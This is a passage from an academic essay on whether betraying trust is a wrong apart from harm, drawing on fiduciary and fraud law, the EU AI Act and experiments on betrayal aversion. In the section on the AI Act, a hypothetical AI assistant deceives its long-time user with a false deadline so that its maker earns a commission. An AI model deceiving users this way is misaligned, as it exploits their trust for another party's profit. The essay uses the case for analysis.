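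But the debunking explanation could also undermine other judgments that most people want to keep. Intruders usually take or break something, so perhaps we object to Ripstein's man with the hairnet only because he reminds us of burglars. Someone willing to say that this intruder wronged nobody can say the same about harmless betrayal. Many defenders of the greater-harm view won't want to say this, because they accept that both the adviser and the man on the train wronged their victims even if nobody lost anything. They then have to explain why our reactions are reliable for harmless manipulation but not for harmless betrayal.

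## What the law treats as a separate wrong and what as aggravation

Reactions to imagined cases may be habits carried over from real betrayals. Judges decide real cases, and they have to give reasons and follow the resulting rule in later cases. If courts have held trusted people liable for centuries even when nobody lost anything, that is some evidence of a considered judgment that disloyalty is wrong apart from its effects.

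As Goodin concedes, the law is limited evidence of what counts as a separate wrong. Some rules exist because they are easy to enforce. Driving at 40 in a 30 zone is illegal even at four in the morning on an empty road, but nobody infers that it wrongs the people asleep nearby. Conversely, no court will hear a complaint that a man manipulated his sister into hosting Christmas, but perhaps only because courts would be very bad at judging such disputes.

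A useful test is to remove the manipulation from the case. If a trusted person is still liable for something a stranger could freely do, the relationship has created its own obligation. If the relationship only raises the penalty for something illegal for everyone, the rule fits the graver-wrong or greater-harm view at least as well as the separate-wrong view.

### Profits that a fiduciary has to give up

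In *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. Before it ran out, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child. The landlord refused, so the child apparently lost nothing when the trustee then took the lease for himself. Lord King, the Lord Chancellor, said he wasn't accusing the trustee of fraud, and admitted it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease". He still ordered him to hand over the lease and the profits made since the renewal.

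*Boardman v Phipps* (1967) goes further. Tom Boardman was solicitor to a family trust that owned 27% of a textile company. He and one of the beneficiaries, Tom Phipps, were worried about the company and suggested that the trust buy a majority stake. A trustee said this was out of the question, so the two men bought one themselves. The trust gained £47,000 on its own holding, and the men made £75,000. Another beneficiary sued because the men hadn't obtained every beneficiary's fully informed consent. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made them give up the profit, less a generous payment for their work. According to Wilde's *Causation and the fiduciary 'No Profit' rule* (2025), the case confirmed that it is irrelevant whether a fiduciary acted in good faith, caused no loss, benefited the principal (the person he acts for) or earned the profit with his own money and effort.

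Nobody was tricked in either case, and a stranger who had taken the lease or bought the shares could have kept the money. So these rules pass the test, and they support the separate-wrong view to the extent that courts recognise a duty of loyalty that a person can breach without manipulating anyone. The UK Supreme Court held in 2014 that an agent who accepts a secret commission holds it on trust for his principal. If the adviser counts as his client's agent, he therefore has to hand over the secret commission whether or not he also lied about the deadline.

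But legal liability under this rule isn't a reliable sign of moral betrayal. In *Boardman*, Lord Denning, in the Court of Appeal, thought the two men had acted openly but mistakenly, and few people would call that a betrayal. The obligation also comes with the role, so a fiduciary betrayal needn't be a betrayal of trust in O'Neil's sense. The child in *Keech*, for example, may have been too young to think anything about his trustee.

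Judges disagree about what the fiduciary does wrong. In the UK Supreme Court's *Rukhadze v Recovery Partners GP Ltd* (2025), three men had worked for businesses that were recovering assets for the family of a dead Georgian billionaire. They took the work for themselves and made about $179 million. They argued that they could have made the same money honestly, for example by resigning earlier. All seven justices rejected the appeal, but for different reasons. For Lord Briggs and the three justices who agreed with him, handing over the profit is part of what a fiduciary owes, so the wrong may simply be keeping it. Lord Leggatt thought that the wrong is using the principal's property, information or opportunities for oneself, and that handing over the profit is a remedy. *Accounting for Profits* (2025), a note in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, points out that this disagreement did not affect the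 result.

On either account, the client's complaint about the commission is separate from her complaint about the lie, but the law doesn't simply add the two together. Wilde notes that a principal may have to choose between the fiduciary's profit and compensation for her own loss.

### Undue influence

The law of undue influence concerns how one person gets another to agree to something, which the profit rule barely addresses. If someone gives away property or signs a contract because another person improperly influenced them, a court can set the transaction aside.

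English courts still regard Lord Nicholls's judgment in the House of Lords case *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001) as the most authoritative statement of the law on undue influence (Hill 2025, *Undue Influence*). It dealt with eight cases in which a wife had put up her share of the family home as security for her husband's debts or business loans. Lord Nicholls described two broad forms of unacceptable conduct. One is open pressure, such as an unlawful threat. The other arises from a relationship in which one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it. Typically, someone trusts another person to look after her interests, and he "betrays this trust by preferring his own interests". He needn't use any particular tactic, because she may be disposed to agree to whatever he proposes. In an 1881 case, a father short of money got his inexperienced children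 to put up their future inheritance as security for his mortgage debts.

This is explicitly called betrayal, but it is one way influence can be undue, not an extra wrong on top of undue influence. That is closer to Greenspan's idea that manipulation is already a breach of trust. Lord Nicholls also said that the principle covers the exploitation of vulnerable people who haven't placed trust in anyone. In both cases, the normal remedy is to set the transaction aside.

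The House of Lords decided in *CIBC Mortgages v Pitt* (1994) that the victim doesn't have to show that the transaction left her worse off. Mr Pitt wanted to borrow £150,000 against the couple's home to play the stock market, and he pressed his wife until she agreed. Estates Gazette's *CIBC Mortgages plc v Pitt* records that the loan form said the money was for a holiday home and that she saw only the form's first and last pages. Lord Browne-Wilkinson reasoned that undue influence of this kind is a type of fraud, and that a fraudster can't defend himself by arguing that his victim got a good deal. Mrs Pitt still lost, because her complaint was against her husband and the lender had no reason to suspect him.

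*Pitt* is good evidence that judges think people can be wronged by how someone gets their consent, even if it does them no harm, but poor evidence that betrayal is special. Mr Pitt used pressure, and the comparison with fraud also applies between strangers. For example, the passenger could ask a court to undo a purchase that the fund's own salesman had obtained by lying, even if the fund had done well.

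Trust makes more difference to what the victim has to prove. If she shows that she trusted the other person with her financial affairs, and that the transaction calls for an explanation, a court will normally infer undue influence unless he can produce evidence against it. In some relationships, including solicitor and client or doctor and patient, she doesn't have to prove that she trusted him. Husband and wife isn't one of them, since spouses are often generous to each other. Even where trust is presumed, the transaction still has to call for an explanation. Lord Nicholls thought it would be absurd to presume undue influence every time a child gives a parent a Christmas present.

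So disadvantage still matters as evidence, although the judges have removed it from the definition. If the client had sold her adviser her house for half its value, he would have to explain the sale, but if she had swapped one fund for another just as good, she would probably have to prove the lie. This gives little support to the greater-harm view, because it concerns what courts can find out. Lord Nicholls's explanation is that people rarely bring these claims unless a transaction has gone badly for them.

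### Fraud by abuse of position

Criminal law gives a cleaner comparison between the adviser and the man on the train, since the UK's Fraud Act 2006 applies to both. Section 4, headed *Fraud by abuse of position*, has three elements:

- The person occupies a position in which he is expected to safeguard another person's financial interests, or not to act against them.
- He dishonestly abuses that position.
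- He intends by doing so to make a gain for himself or someone else, to cause a loss, or to expose someone to a risk of loss.

The explanatory notes to the *Fraud Act 2006* quote the Law Commission, a law reform advisory body, on which relationships the offence covers. These include relationships between professional and client, trustee and beneficiary, and employee and employer. The offence can also arise within a family, in voluntary work, or anywhere else the parties aren't at arm's length.

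The adviser could be guilty even if the fund doubled, because he meant to earn a commission. Section 2 of the Act, which covers lies told by anyone, doesn't require a loss either. The man on the train commits fraud as soon as he dishonestly tells the passenger about the false deadline, intending to profit from it, even if she ignores him. Guilt without loss is therefore not specific to betrayal of trust. Section 4 differs from section 2 in that it doesn't require a lie.

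Suppose the adviser knows that his client's favourable savings rate will lapse on Friday unless she renews it. He says nothing, so that he can sell her a fund the following week. Under section 4, an omission can be an abuse of position, so if a jury thinks he was dishonest, he has committed fraud. A stranger who knew about the rate could keep quiet without committing any offence. The relationship creates an obligation, as it did in *Boardman*. Because section 4 requires dishonesty, it doesn't cover honest people like Boardman, which makes it a better guide to what people ordinarily mean by betrayal.

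The law treats the two men's actual lie differently. Section 1 of the Act makes abuse of position one of three ways to commit the single offence of fraud, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison for all three. The adviser has committed fraud in two of these ways and the man on the train in one, but Parliament did not create a separate crime of betrayal. It may only have wanted to keep the statute simple, but its choice does not support counting two wrongs in the original case.

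### Longer sentences for abusing trust

In the United States, federal sentencing guidelines treat abuse of trust mainly as an aggravation. Section 3B1.3, reproduced in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Abuse of Position of Trust or Use of Special Skill* (2013), adds two offence levels if the defendant abused a position of public or private trust in a way that "significantly facilitated the commission or concealment of the offense". The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2025) still quoted the two-level increase that March, in the case of a woman sentenced to 24 months for theft from a programme that received federal funds.

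Under the sentencing table, a two-level increase works more like a multiplication than a fixed addition. For someone with little or no criminal record, going from level 20 to level 22 raises the bottom of the recommended range from 33 months to 41, and going from level 30 to level 32 raises it from 97 months to 121. Both are increases of about a quarter. That fits the graver-wrong view better than it fits a separate wrong of fixed weight, but it is only limited evidence because the table treats nearly every other adjustment the same way.

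The wording fits the greater-harm view too. A betrayal increases the sentence only if it made the crime significantly easier to commit or hide. The same two-level increase applies to a person who used a special skill, such as a chemist who makes illegal drugs, even if he betrayed nobody. The Commission's commentary even extends the increase to impostors, such as a man who poses as an investment broker. He never held the position of trust, but his victims relied on him as if he did.

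The greater-harm view doesn't fully explain the increase. For fraud, the guidelines already raise the offence level according to how much money was involved, and the two levels for abuse of trust are added to that. A defender of the view has to say that these two levels reflect something the loss figure leaves out, perhaps the difficulty of catching trusted offenders. The guideline also treats trust differently from skill, since a judge can combine an increase for abuse of trust, but not one based on skill alone, with an increase for leading a criminal group.

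A judge also may not increase a sentence for abuse of trust if the definition of the offence already takes it into account. This rule against counting the same feature twice resembles Healey's worry about doubling wrongs. The rule assumes that trust is one fact about the crime, which the law can count either in defining the offence or in setting the sentence.

There is also a dispute about whose trust matters. Rozent, in *Abandoning the Victim Requirement*, argues against limiting the sentence increase to defendants who abused the victim's trust. The paper begins with the president of a small engineering firm who pleaded guilty to evading income tax. The victim of tax evasion is the government, which needn't have trusted him in the relevant way. If judges should lengthen his sentence because he abused his position at the firm, the increase would be for using a position of trust as a tool,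 not for betraying the victim. That is nearer to what O'Neil calls abusing trust.

### Whether the no-loss rules are only deterrents

Sentencing rules give the separate-wrong view little support, so its best legal evidence is the fiduciary's duty to give up profits that cost the principal nothing. Defenders of the greater-harm view can reasonably reply that disloyalty usually harms people but is hard to detect, so courts use rules like the one in *Keech* to forbid a whole class of conduct in advance, as a speed limit does, whether or not anyone was hurt in the case at hand.

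Judges have been saying this for about three hundred years. Lord King seems to have worried that if trustees could take leases that landlords wouldn't renew for the trust, they would have a reason not to try very hard for the renewal. In 1747, Lord Hardwicke set aside a trustee's purchase of trust land at a public sale, although another person had made the winning bid on the trustee's behalf. He said it wasn't enough that nobody could prove fraud, because a trustee can conceal it. In 1896, Lord Herschell denied that the rule was "founded upon principles of morality" (quoted in Wiss-Carline's 2026 summary of *Rukhadze*). He based it on the danger that self-interest would sway the fiduciary and so harm the people he was bound to protect.

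This explains *Boardman* very well. A rule that exists to remove temptation will sometimes catch people who weren't tempted, so we needn't believe that Boardman wronged anyone. The same reasoning explains why courts won't listen to a fiduciary who says his principal would have agreed if asked, since often only the fiduciary knows the facts that would settle the question.

Deterrence is less good at explaining how much the fiduciary has to pay. Suppose an adviser takes a secret commission of £1,000 and has a one in four chance of being caught. If he only has to give the money back when caught, he still gains £750 on average. To deter him, a court would have to take at least £4,000. Even if he were certain to be caught, he would only end up where he started. In *Rukhadze*, Lord Leggatt similarly asked why courts don't demand three times the profit if deterrence is the aim. The three men in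 that case kept about $45 million, because the trial judge allowed them a quarter of the profit for their work and skill.

Someone who thinks the duty to account exists to deter disloyalty can answer that criminal penalties and lost reputations add to the deterrence, and that knowing they can't keep the money is enough to deter many people. Lord Briggs called the duty the main disincentive to disloyalty apart from loyalty itself. Still, taking exactly the profit makes more sense if the profit was never the fiduciary's to keep.

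In *Rukhadze* (2025), a set of comments circulated to other private lawyers on the day of the judgment, Robert Stevens of the University of Oxford asks what Lord Briggs would think the rule should be if it turned out to have no effect on how fiduciaries behave. If the adviser should have to hand over the commission even then, deterrence can't be the whole justification. Stevens thinks that handing over the profit is simply what loyalty requires, and that Lord Briggs was inconsistent to say this and also describe the rule as a deterrent. That seems a little harsh, since a court can enforce a duty for its own sake and also welcome the deterrent effect. But his question is a fair test, and someone who finds it obvious that the adviser should still pay has a reason to doubt the greater-harm view.

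The American legal scholar John Langbein complained that *Boardman* tells trustees not to create value for their beneficiaries if they might benefit too. Lord Leggatt said that an argument for relaxing the rule would deserve serious consideration where the fiduciary acted honestly, the principal gained, and the gain was only possible because the fiduciary invested his own money. Because these conditions combine good faith with benefit, they don't test the two separately, and we can't tell how he would treat a fiduciary who acted dishonestly but accidentally benefited his principal.

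The deterrence reply therefore makes liability without loss weaker evidence that there can be a wrong without harm. It doesn't show that disloyalty is wrong only because of the harm it causes, since people also want to deter things that are wrong in themselves. Even Lord Herschell, who comes closest to the greater-harm view, took for granted that the fiduciary was already *bound* to protect someone.

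### The harm condition in the EU AI Act

European legislators took nearly the opposite approach to manipulation by AI systems. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under certain conditions. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead someone to make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. And this must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

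In a hypothetical case, a woman has used an AI assistant for years to run her household finances. It falsely tells her that an insurance quote expires at midnight, because the company behind it earns a commission. She buys the policy, which costs £40 a year more than an equally good one. A human agent who did this might have to give up the commission, and might also be guilty of fraud. The assistant has deceived her and changed her decision, but £40 is probably not significant harm, so Article 5(1)(a) probably doesn't apply.

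Her trust counts under the article only if it helps the system meet that threshold. The next paragraph bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, and it has the same harm condition. The structure of Article 5 therefore follows the greater-harm view.

This doesn't mean that its drafters held that view, since a harm threshold can have practical reasons, as can a rule that ignores harm. Breaches of Article 5 can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so legislators may want to keep the ban for serious cases. EU consumer law already prohibits misleading commercial practices without requiring significant harm, so the company might well be liable for the false deadline anyway.

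Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that the ban is too weak to protect people who confide in chatbots. He is mainly concerned with chatbots that offer a kind of therapy. Companies give them names, faces and personalities, which makes users trust them more and, he thinks, makes users easier to manipulate. The Act counts harm that builds up over time, but Krook doubts that it will prevent a chatbot from worsening someone's state of mind over months of conversations that each seem insignificant. He also thinks it is not enough to tell users that they are talking to a machine, since they can grow attached to it anyway, and there is some evidence that such labels increase trust.

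These are objections within the greater-harm view. Krook complains that the Act will miss harm that is gradual and hard to trace, and a better harm test would answer most of his objections. He doesn't argue that a chatbot that exploits a user's trust wrongs her even if she isn't harmed.

### Information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, has proposed something closer to the rule in *Keech*. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he argued that some online companies are in a similar position to doctors and lawyers. People depend on these companies and reveal a great deal to them, but can't see what they do with the information. The companies also encourage people to trust them. Balkin concluded that the law should require such companies to act loyally towards their users. He thought they should owe users less than a doctor owes patients and could still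 make money from users' data, but shouldn't behave like con artists, who win people's trust in order to use it against them.

An AI assistant that gives personal advice looks like a stronger case for a duty of loyalty than the search engines and social networks Balkin was mainly writing about. If its maker had that duty, the woman with the insurance policy could complain about the hidden commission without showing that £40 was a significant harm. The duty would fall on the company, so nobody would have to decide whether software can be disloyal.

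Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). One of their objections is that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders, and what is good for shareholders may be bad for users. Balkin replies that directors have to keep their companies within the law, so a statutory duty to users would limit the pursuit of profit much as safety laws do. That seems right as long as the statute makes clear which duty comes first.

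Khan and Pozen's other main objection is harder to answer. A doctor's interests sometimes conflict with her patients', but a company that makes its money from targeted advertising always has a conflict with its users, because it earns more when they spend longer on the site and reveal more about themselves. A strict duty of loyalty would forbid its basic business, and if the duty were weakened enough to allow that business, it might not forbid very much. They also feared that the language of loyalty would make dominant companies look respectable and draw attention away from reforms such as breaking them up.

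How far this applies to AI assistants depends on how the companies that run them make money. A company funded by subscriptions could be loyal to its users at fairly little cost, although it would still have a reason to keep them subscribed. A company that takes a commission on whatever its assistant recommends would have much the same conflict of interest as the adviser.

US legislators have tried to write a duty of this kind. Senator Brian Schatz's Data Care Act, first introduced in 2018, would have imposed duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality on online services, but every version introduced up to 2023 lapsed. Under the 2018 bill's duty of loyalty, a company could not use people's personal data to benefit itself at their expense if this would foreseeably cause them material physical or financial harm, or if the use "would be unexpected and highly offensive" to a reasonable user, even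 without such harm. The second condition comes nearer to recognising a betrayal, but it covers only the use of personal data. An assistant that told every user the same lie about a midnight deadline, without using anything it knew about them, would not have breached it.

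## Experiments and surveys on how people respond to betrayal

Experiments can study reactions to betrayal without the concerns about deterrence and proof that shape legal rules. Economists mostly use games played for small sums of money, which let them fix the losses exactly. They look for *betrayal aversion*, an unwillingness to risk being let down by a person when you would accept the same risk from chance.

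### Risking money on a person or on chance

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008) studied 833 students in six countries. In their trust game, two anonymous players, an investor and her partner, get 10 points each if the investor chooses the safe option. If she trusts her partner instead, he can either give them both 15 points or take 22 and leave her with 8. In a random version, the possible payments are the same, but a lottery determines which ones the players get, so the partner can't betray her. A point was worth a dollar in the United States and a comparable amount elsewhere.

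The researchers asked each investor how likely the good outcome would have to be for her to take the risk. Someone who cared only about her average winnings would say 2/7, or about 29%, because 15 × 2/7 + 8 × 5/7 = 10. If the true chance was at least as high as her answer, she played, and otherwise she got the safe 10 points. Her answer couldn't change the true chance, so she had no reason to exaggerate.

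On average, people demanded a chance 15 percentage points higher when the outcome depended on a person. They would have given the same answer in both versions if they had cared only about the odds and the payments.

| Country | Extra chance demanded (percentage points) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Oman | 25 | Yes |
| United States | 22 | Yes |
| Turkey | 16 | Yes |
| Switzerland | 11 | Only at the lenient 10% level |
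| China | 9 | No |
| Brazil | 8 | No |

The results for China and Brazil don't rule out that people there mind betrayal. Only about 21 Chinese students played the investor in each version, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Bohnet and colleagues also give a simple model of what betrayal costs. Let 15 points be worth 1 to the investor and 8 points through bad luck be worth 0. If she ends up with 8 points because her partner betrayed her, that is worth less than nothing on this scale, −*b*. Let *s* be the lowest chance she accepts from the lottery. The lowest chance she accepts from a person is then

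p = (s + b) / (1 + b).

Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2011) report that the American students wanted, on average, at least a 54% chance of winning before they would trust a person. That makes their average for the random version about 32%, and *b* roughly 0.48. So for them, getting 8 points through betrayal was worse than getting 8 through bad luck by nearly half the difference between winning and losing.

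A defender of the greater-harm view can treat *b* as one more harm, like the client's self-doubt. But these games are a better model of the man on the train than of the adviser, because they pair strangers who have no special obligations to each other. Researchers have hardly tested whether people are more averse to betrayal by someone they know than by a stranger.

### Not wanting to find out

Investors in these experiments didn't know the true odds when they answered, and they may have expected different odds from people than from a lottery. An investor who expected good odds might have seen anything worse as a loss and demanded better odds. Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, tried to remove this problem by keeping the chance of betrayal fixed and varying whether investors could find out if they had been betrayed.

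In one experiment, investors could take a safe $5 or trust a partner, who then either split $30 evenly or kept $28 and left the investor $2. When the partner's own decision set the payment, 65.4% of investors trusted. In a second version, a computer set the payment by drawing at random from all the partners' decisions, and 92% took the risk. The odds were the same, and an investor who received $2 still knew that some partner had been untrustworthy, but not whether it was her own. When investors could choose between the two methods, all of them took the risk, and 46% chose the computer.

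About two-thirds of the partners chose to keep the $28. Investors who took the risk still earned $6.38 on average, so those who played safe gave up money. Investors' comments suggest why. One man who chose the computer said that betrayal by a human would offend him. An investor in the computer version said he would feel neutral about a low payment because the computer had decided it.

Investors were more willing to take the risk when their partner's decision would be hidden from them, even though partners were just as likely to choose betrayal either way. If investors had objected only to having a disloyal partner, hiding the decision shouldn't have mattered. Many of them seem to have been avoiding the pain of discovering a betrayal. This favours the greater-harm view, because that pain is a harm.

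But people can prefer not to know about a wrong without thinking that their ignorance makes it less wrong. A woman who would rather not hear about her husband's affair can still think it wrong for him to have one, however discreet he is. The computer version also changed more than what investors knew, because an investor's own partner no longer decided how much she received. Even if he chose to betray her, his choice might not have cost her anything. A related article, *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion* (Aimone and Houser, 2011), acknowledges that past studies hadn't separated a dislike of being personally betrayed from a dislike of knowing about it.

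The size of the effect is also uncertain. Investors in the ordinary version hadn't read the explanation of how the computer used the partners' decisions. When Aimone and Houser reran that version with the explanation included, 85% of investors trusted, which wasn't significantly lower than 92%. With the original and rerun results combined, the difference just missed the usual standard of significance. Some of the original gap may therefore have come from the instructions.

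Hiding betrayal affected the partners too. In the earlier experiments, they didn't know that some investors would never find out what they had done. When Aimone and Houser told everyone this, the share of partners who chose betrayal rose from 66.3% to 85.3%. In this version, 58.8% of investors trusted their partners, which returned only $3.91 on average. Both groups were also in one room this time, which may also have affected the results, but *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?*, by Li and Cox, likewise found that more people chose betrayal when it was hidden.

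Some partners apparently held back because they didn't want to hurt the investor or have her think badly of them. O'Neil argues that hiding a betrayal doesn't lessen the insult, but these partners behaved as if hiding it made it easier to justify. Their behavior is a poor guide to what they think is right, though, because they stood to make an extra $13.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later studies have found betrayal aversion less consistently. Fetchenhauer and Dunning note that a 2007 study by Hong and Bohnet only partly replicated the original American result. Two laboratory studies with 841 participants in total found no betrayal aversion. The average perceived chance of winning was the same in the trust games and the lotteries, and people were more willing to risk their money on a person than on a lottery.

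Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, suggest that people trust partly because of a norm, not only out of self-interest. For example, an investor might feel that refusing to trust her partner would imply that he was dishonest. Refusing trust would then insult a person, much as trust honours him in O'Neil's account. Such a norm would also make betrayal aversion hard to measure, because an investor could dread betrayal and still feel she ought to take the risk.

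Most of these experiments compare different groups of people, but Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, had each of 56 students play both a trust game and a matching game of chance. 44.6% of the students demanded better odds from a person than from chance, 32.1% did the reverse, and the rest treated the two alike. The average student demanded only 4.1 percentage points more from a person. Among those who treated the two differently, the split was 25 to 18. Tossing a coin 43 times would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so some of the students' answers may have been noise.

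Other recent work supports the original finding. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo had people rely on either a human or a machine that made choices with the same probabilities as humans. Participants trusted the human less, even after the researchers allowed for participants' beliefs about how others would behave and their attitudes to unknown odds. *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* compares financial risks with matched risks of betrayal and measures brain activity. Its reviewers pointed out that the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance. Doing so would have made it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

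Some people probably dislike betrayal a good deal more than an equal loss from chance, but how many do, and how much more, seems to depend on the experiment's design. The average in the six-country study may well be too high.

### Judging the same act by different people

None of these games measures whether people think betrayal is wrong. Surprisingly few studies compare how people judge the same act by a close person and by a stranger. *Relational Context Effects on Moral Judgment* quotes the psychologist Paul Bloom's complaint that most research is about how people judge the behaviour of unrelated strangers, although most real moral judgments are about people in particular relationships.

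In three early experiments, reported in *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions*, Haidt and Baron (1996) gave people stories about someone who harmed another person, either by acting or by failing to act. They varied whether the two characters were friends or strangers, and whether one was the other's superior or equal. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018) cite these experiments as evidence that people may judge the same behaviour quite differently depending on who did it and what others expected of someone in that role. But they also say that nobody had systematically tested how social context affects moral judgment.

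Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff's 2003 research on crime and product safety came closer to the question. Aimone and colleagues report that, in one of its comparisons, people saw more betrayal in treason by a military officer than by an orchestra conductor. Participants also wanted harsher punishments for people who committed the crimes they were supposed to prevent, such as a day care worker who abuses a child.

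These judgments seem to depend on the person's duty. The conductor is a citizen, and his country may trust him not to sell its secrets, but nobody has put him in charge of protecting them. This fits the earlier case of hidden distrust, in which the adviser's role seemed to explain what the client's trust could not. But the comparison doesn't hold harm fixed. An officer usually knows more secrets than a conductor, and participants may have assumed that his treason did more damage. Even if they didn't, a harsher punishment could be for a second wrong or for a graver version of the same one.

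A better experiment would give people the case of equal damage, ask who acted worse, and then ask how much each woman had lost. If people who judged the losses equal still condemned the adviser more, the greater-harm view would be hard to defend. To test the separate-wrong view against the graver-wrong view, the researchers could add that the adviser had apologised for the lie and repaid the money, then ask whether he still had something to apologise for.

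### What betrayal does to people

The greater-harm view predicts that betrayal by a trusted person does more lasting damage than similar treatment by a stranger. Much of the research on this follows the psychologist Jennifer Freyd, whose theory of *betrayal trauma*, developed in the 1990s, concerns abuse by someone the victim depends on. A child who needs her father's care can't easily avoid him when he abuses her, and Freyd proposed that she may protect the relationship by failing to notice or remember what he did. The claim about memory is controversial. If Freyd is right, dependence can suppress vigilance even in someone who has every reason to be suspicious, whereas the client isn't vigilant because she assumes her adviser is honest.

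Surveys in this tradition ask people whether they have suffered various kinds of mistreatment, whether the person responsible was close to them, and how their mental and physical health is now. People mistreated by someone close tend to report worse health than those mistreated by someone who wasn't. But abuse by a parent often starts earlier, lasts longer and happens more often than abuse by a stranger, and any of these could account for the difference. The victim may also lose the person she would otherwise have turned to for help. The surveys also rely on memory, and those who are unhappiest now may be more likely to remember what happened as a betrayal.

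There is similar evidence about less extreme cases. In research reported by SPSP, a professional society of psychologists, over a thousand people described someone they had thought was good but who turned out to be bad. The bigger the reversal, the less confident they were in judging whether people in general are good, and the more cynical they were about human nature. This resembles the self-doubt and later distrust in the case of the invented figures for the client. The finding is also a correlation, and cynical people may simply be more likely to say that an old friend turned out to be bad.

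Lalot, in *The unkindest cut of all*, says that researchers lack up-to-date knowledge about which betrayals people are likely to experience in close relationships and how their consequences differ. Better data would help show how betrayal harms people, but even proof of that harm wouldn't settle whether betrayal is a separate wrong. Someone who thinks it is can say that betrayal hurts so much *because* victims recognise the wrong, much as Nagel explained the unhappiness of discovering a betrayal.

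### Airbags that kill

Koehler and Gershoff's best-known experiment tested betrayal by an airbag rather than by a person. They asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious accident, the driver of Car A had a 2% chance of dying. The driver of Car B had a 1% chance of dying from the crash, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the airbag as it inflated. More than two-thirds of participants chose Car A.

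In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 drivers of Car A would die, compared with 101 drivers of Car B, one of them killed by the airbag. Most participants chose Car A, accepting about twice the risk of death to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of being killed by the airbag. People who chose between plain risks of 2% and 1.01% preferred 1.01%, so the participants hadn't misunderstood the numbers. Koehler and Gershoff found similar results with vaccines and smoke alarms.

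The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that this choice comes from a moral rule of thumb, "Punish, and do not reward, betrayals of trust." The rule works well for babysitters and security guards. A family robbed by its babysitter loses its confidence in babysitters as well as its money, so it makes sense to discourage such conduct. But Sunstein thinks people should choose whichever airbag makes them safer overall, and that the rule misfires when it leads them to choose a less safe one.

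Koehler and Gershoff replied that the choice may be reasonable. An airbag that kills someone who would have survived the crash can make that person's family distrust car makers and safety regulators and feel more vulnerable in general. In one of their studies, people's sense that the social order was breaking down helped explain how upset they were by such failures. The two researchers see nothing irrational in giving something up to avoid betrayal, though they don't think people should avoid it whatever the sacrifice.

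Sunstein replied that people choosing a car would have to be extraordinarily altruistic to risk their own lives to protect the public's confidence in airbags. He also argued that the defence is circular, because an airbag death has these further effects only if people are already averse to betrayal.

The charge of circularity isn't decisive, because someone who is terrified of spiders has a reason to avoid them even if the terror is the only harm they would do him. The numbers are a bigger problem for Koehler and Gershoff. In 10,000 accidents, choosing Car A prevents one airbag death but leads to 100 more deaths from the crashes themselves, and it is hard to believe that the one death does as much damage as the other hundred.

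Later evidence also suggests that strong feelings drive the choice. *Safety First?*, by Koehler and Gershoff, reports five studies in which people were more willing to choose the safer product when something dampened their emotional response, such as positive imagery or a picture of the risks. They were also more willing to choose it for somebody else than for themselves. Sunstein had expected people to choose much the same way for friends and relatives as for themselves, which would have suggested a moral judgment more than a personal taste.

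Betrayal may not fully explain the effect, which also shrank when the product failed by omission instead of by action. Participants may partly have disliked the idea of a device actively killing them. Many people refuse vaccines for a similar reason, worrying more about harm from the injection than about a greater risk from the disease. Paul Weirich, another of Sunstein's critics, pointed out that people don't seem to apply the rule to anaesthesia, which can kill patients during surgery.

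The experiment gives some support to the suspicion that people condemn harmless betrayals out of habit. Hill asked for an independent reason to distrust an intuition, and the airbag choice is evidence that people can react as if betrayed in cases that don't justify it. But their mistake is about what can betray someone, so it doesn't show that they are wrong to condemn real betrayals that do no harm. Someone who holds the separate-wrong view can agree with Sunstein about airbags and still condemn the adviser whose client lost nothing.

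In Baier's terms, drivers rely on an airbag much as Kant's neighbours relied on his walks, and the airbag has no obligations to them. Its manufacturer does, and a driver could reasonably feel betrayed if the company had hidden the danger. But nobody had lied to the participants or broken a promise to them. They knew the risk to a hundredth of a percent before they chose, and most of them still chose the more dangerous car. A feeling of betrayal is therefore poor evidence that anything has betrayed us, and it can't settle whether an AI system can betray us.

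## Experiments on trust and covert influence by AI assistants

Whether or not an AI system can betray anyone, the greater-harm view applies to AI assistants if people who trust an assistant check what it tells them less carefully, and covert attempts to influence them work better as a result. In an ideal test, an assistant would give the same misleading advice to two groups who differed only in how much they trusted it. Few experiments come close. Most researchers vary what the assistant tells people but not how much people trust it, so they learn how well a message works but not how much trust contributes.

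### Whether people lower their guard

People seem to resist an AI system less than they resist another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies that Tomaino and Jung published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the opposite side. Some thought the partner was a chatbot and others thought it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and so were persuaded more.

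In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person. Many said that it can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance, so they saw little point in arguing, which is not exactly the same as trusting it.

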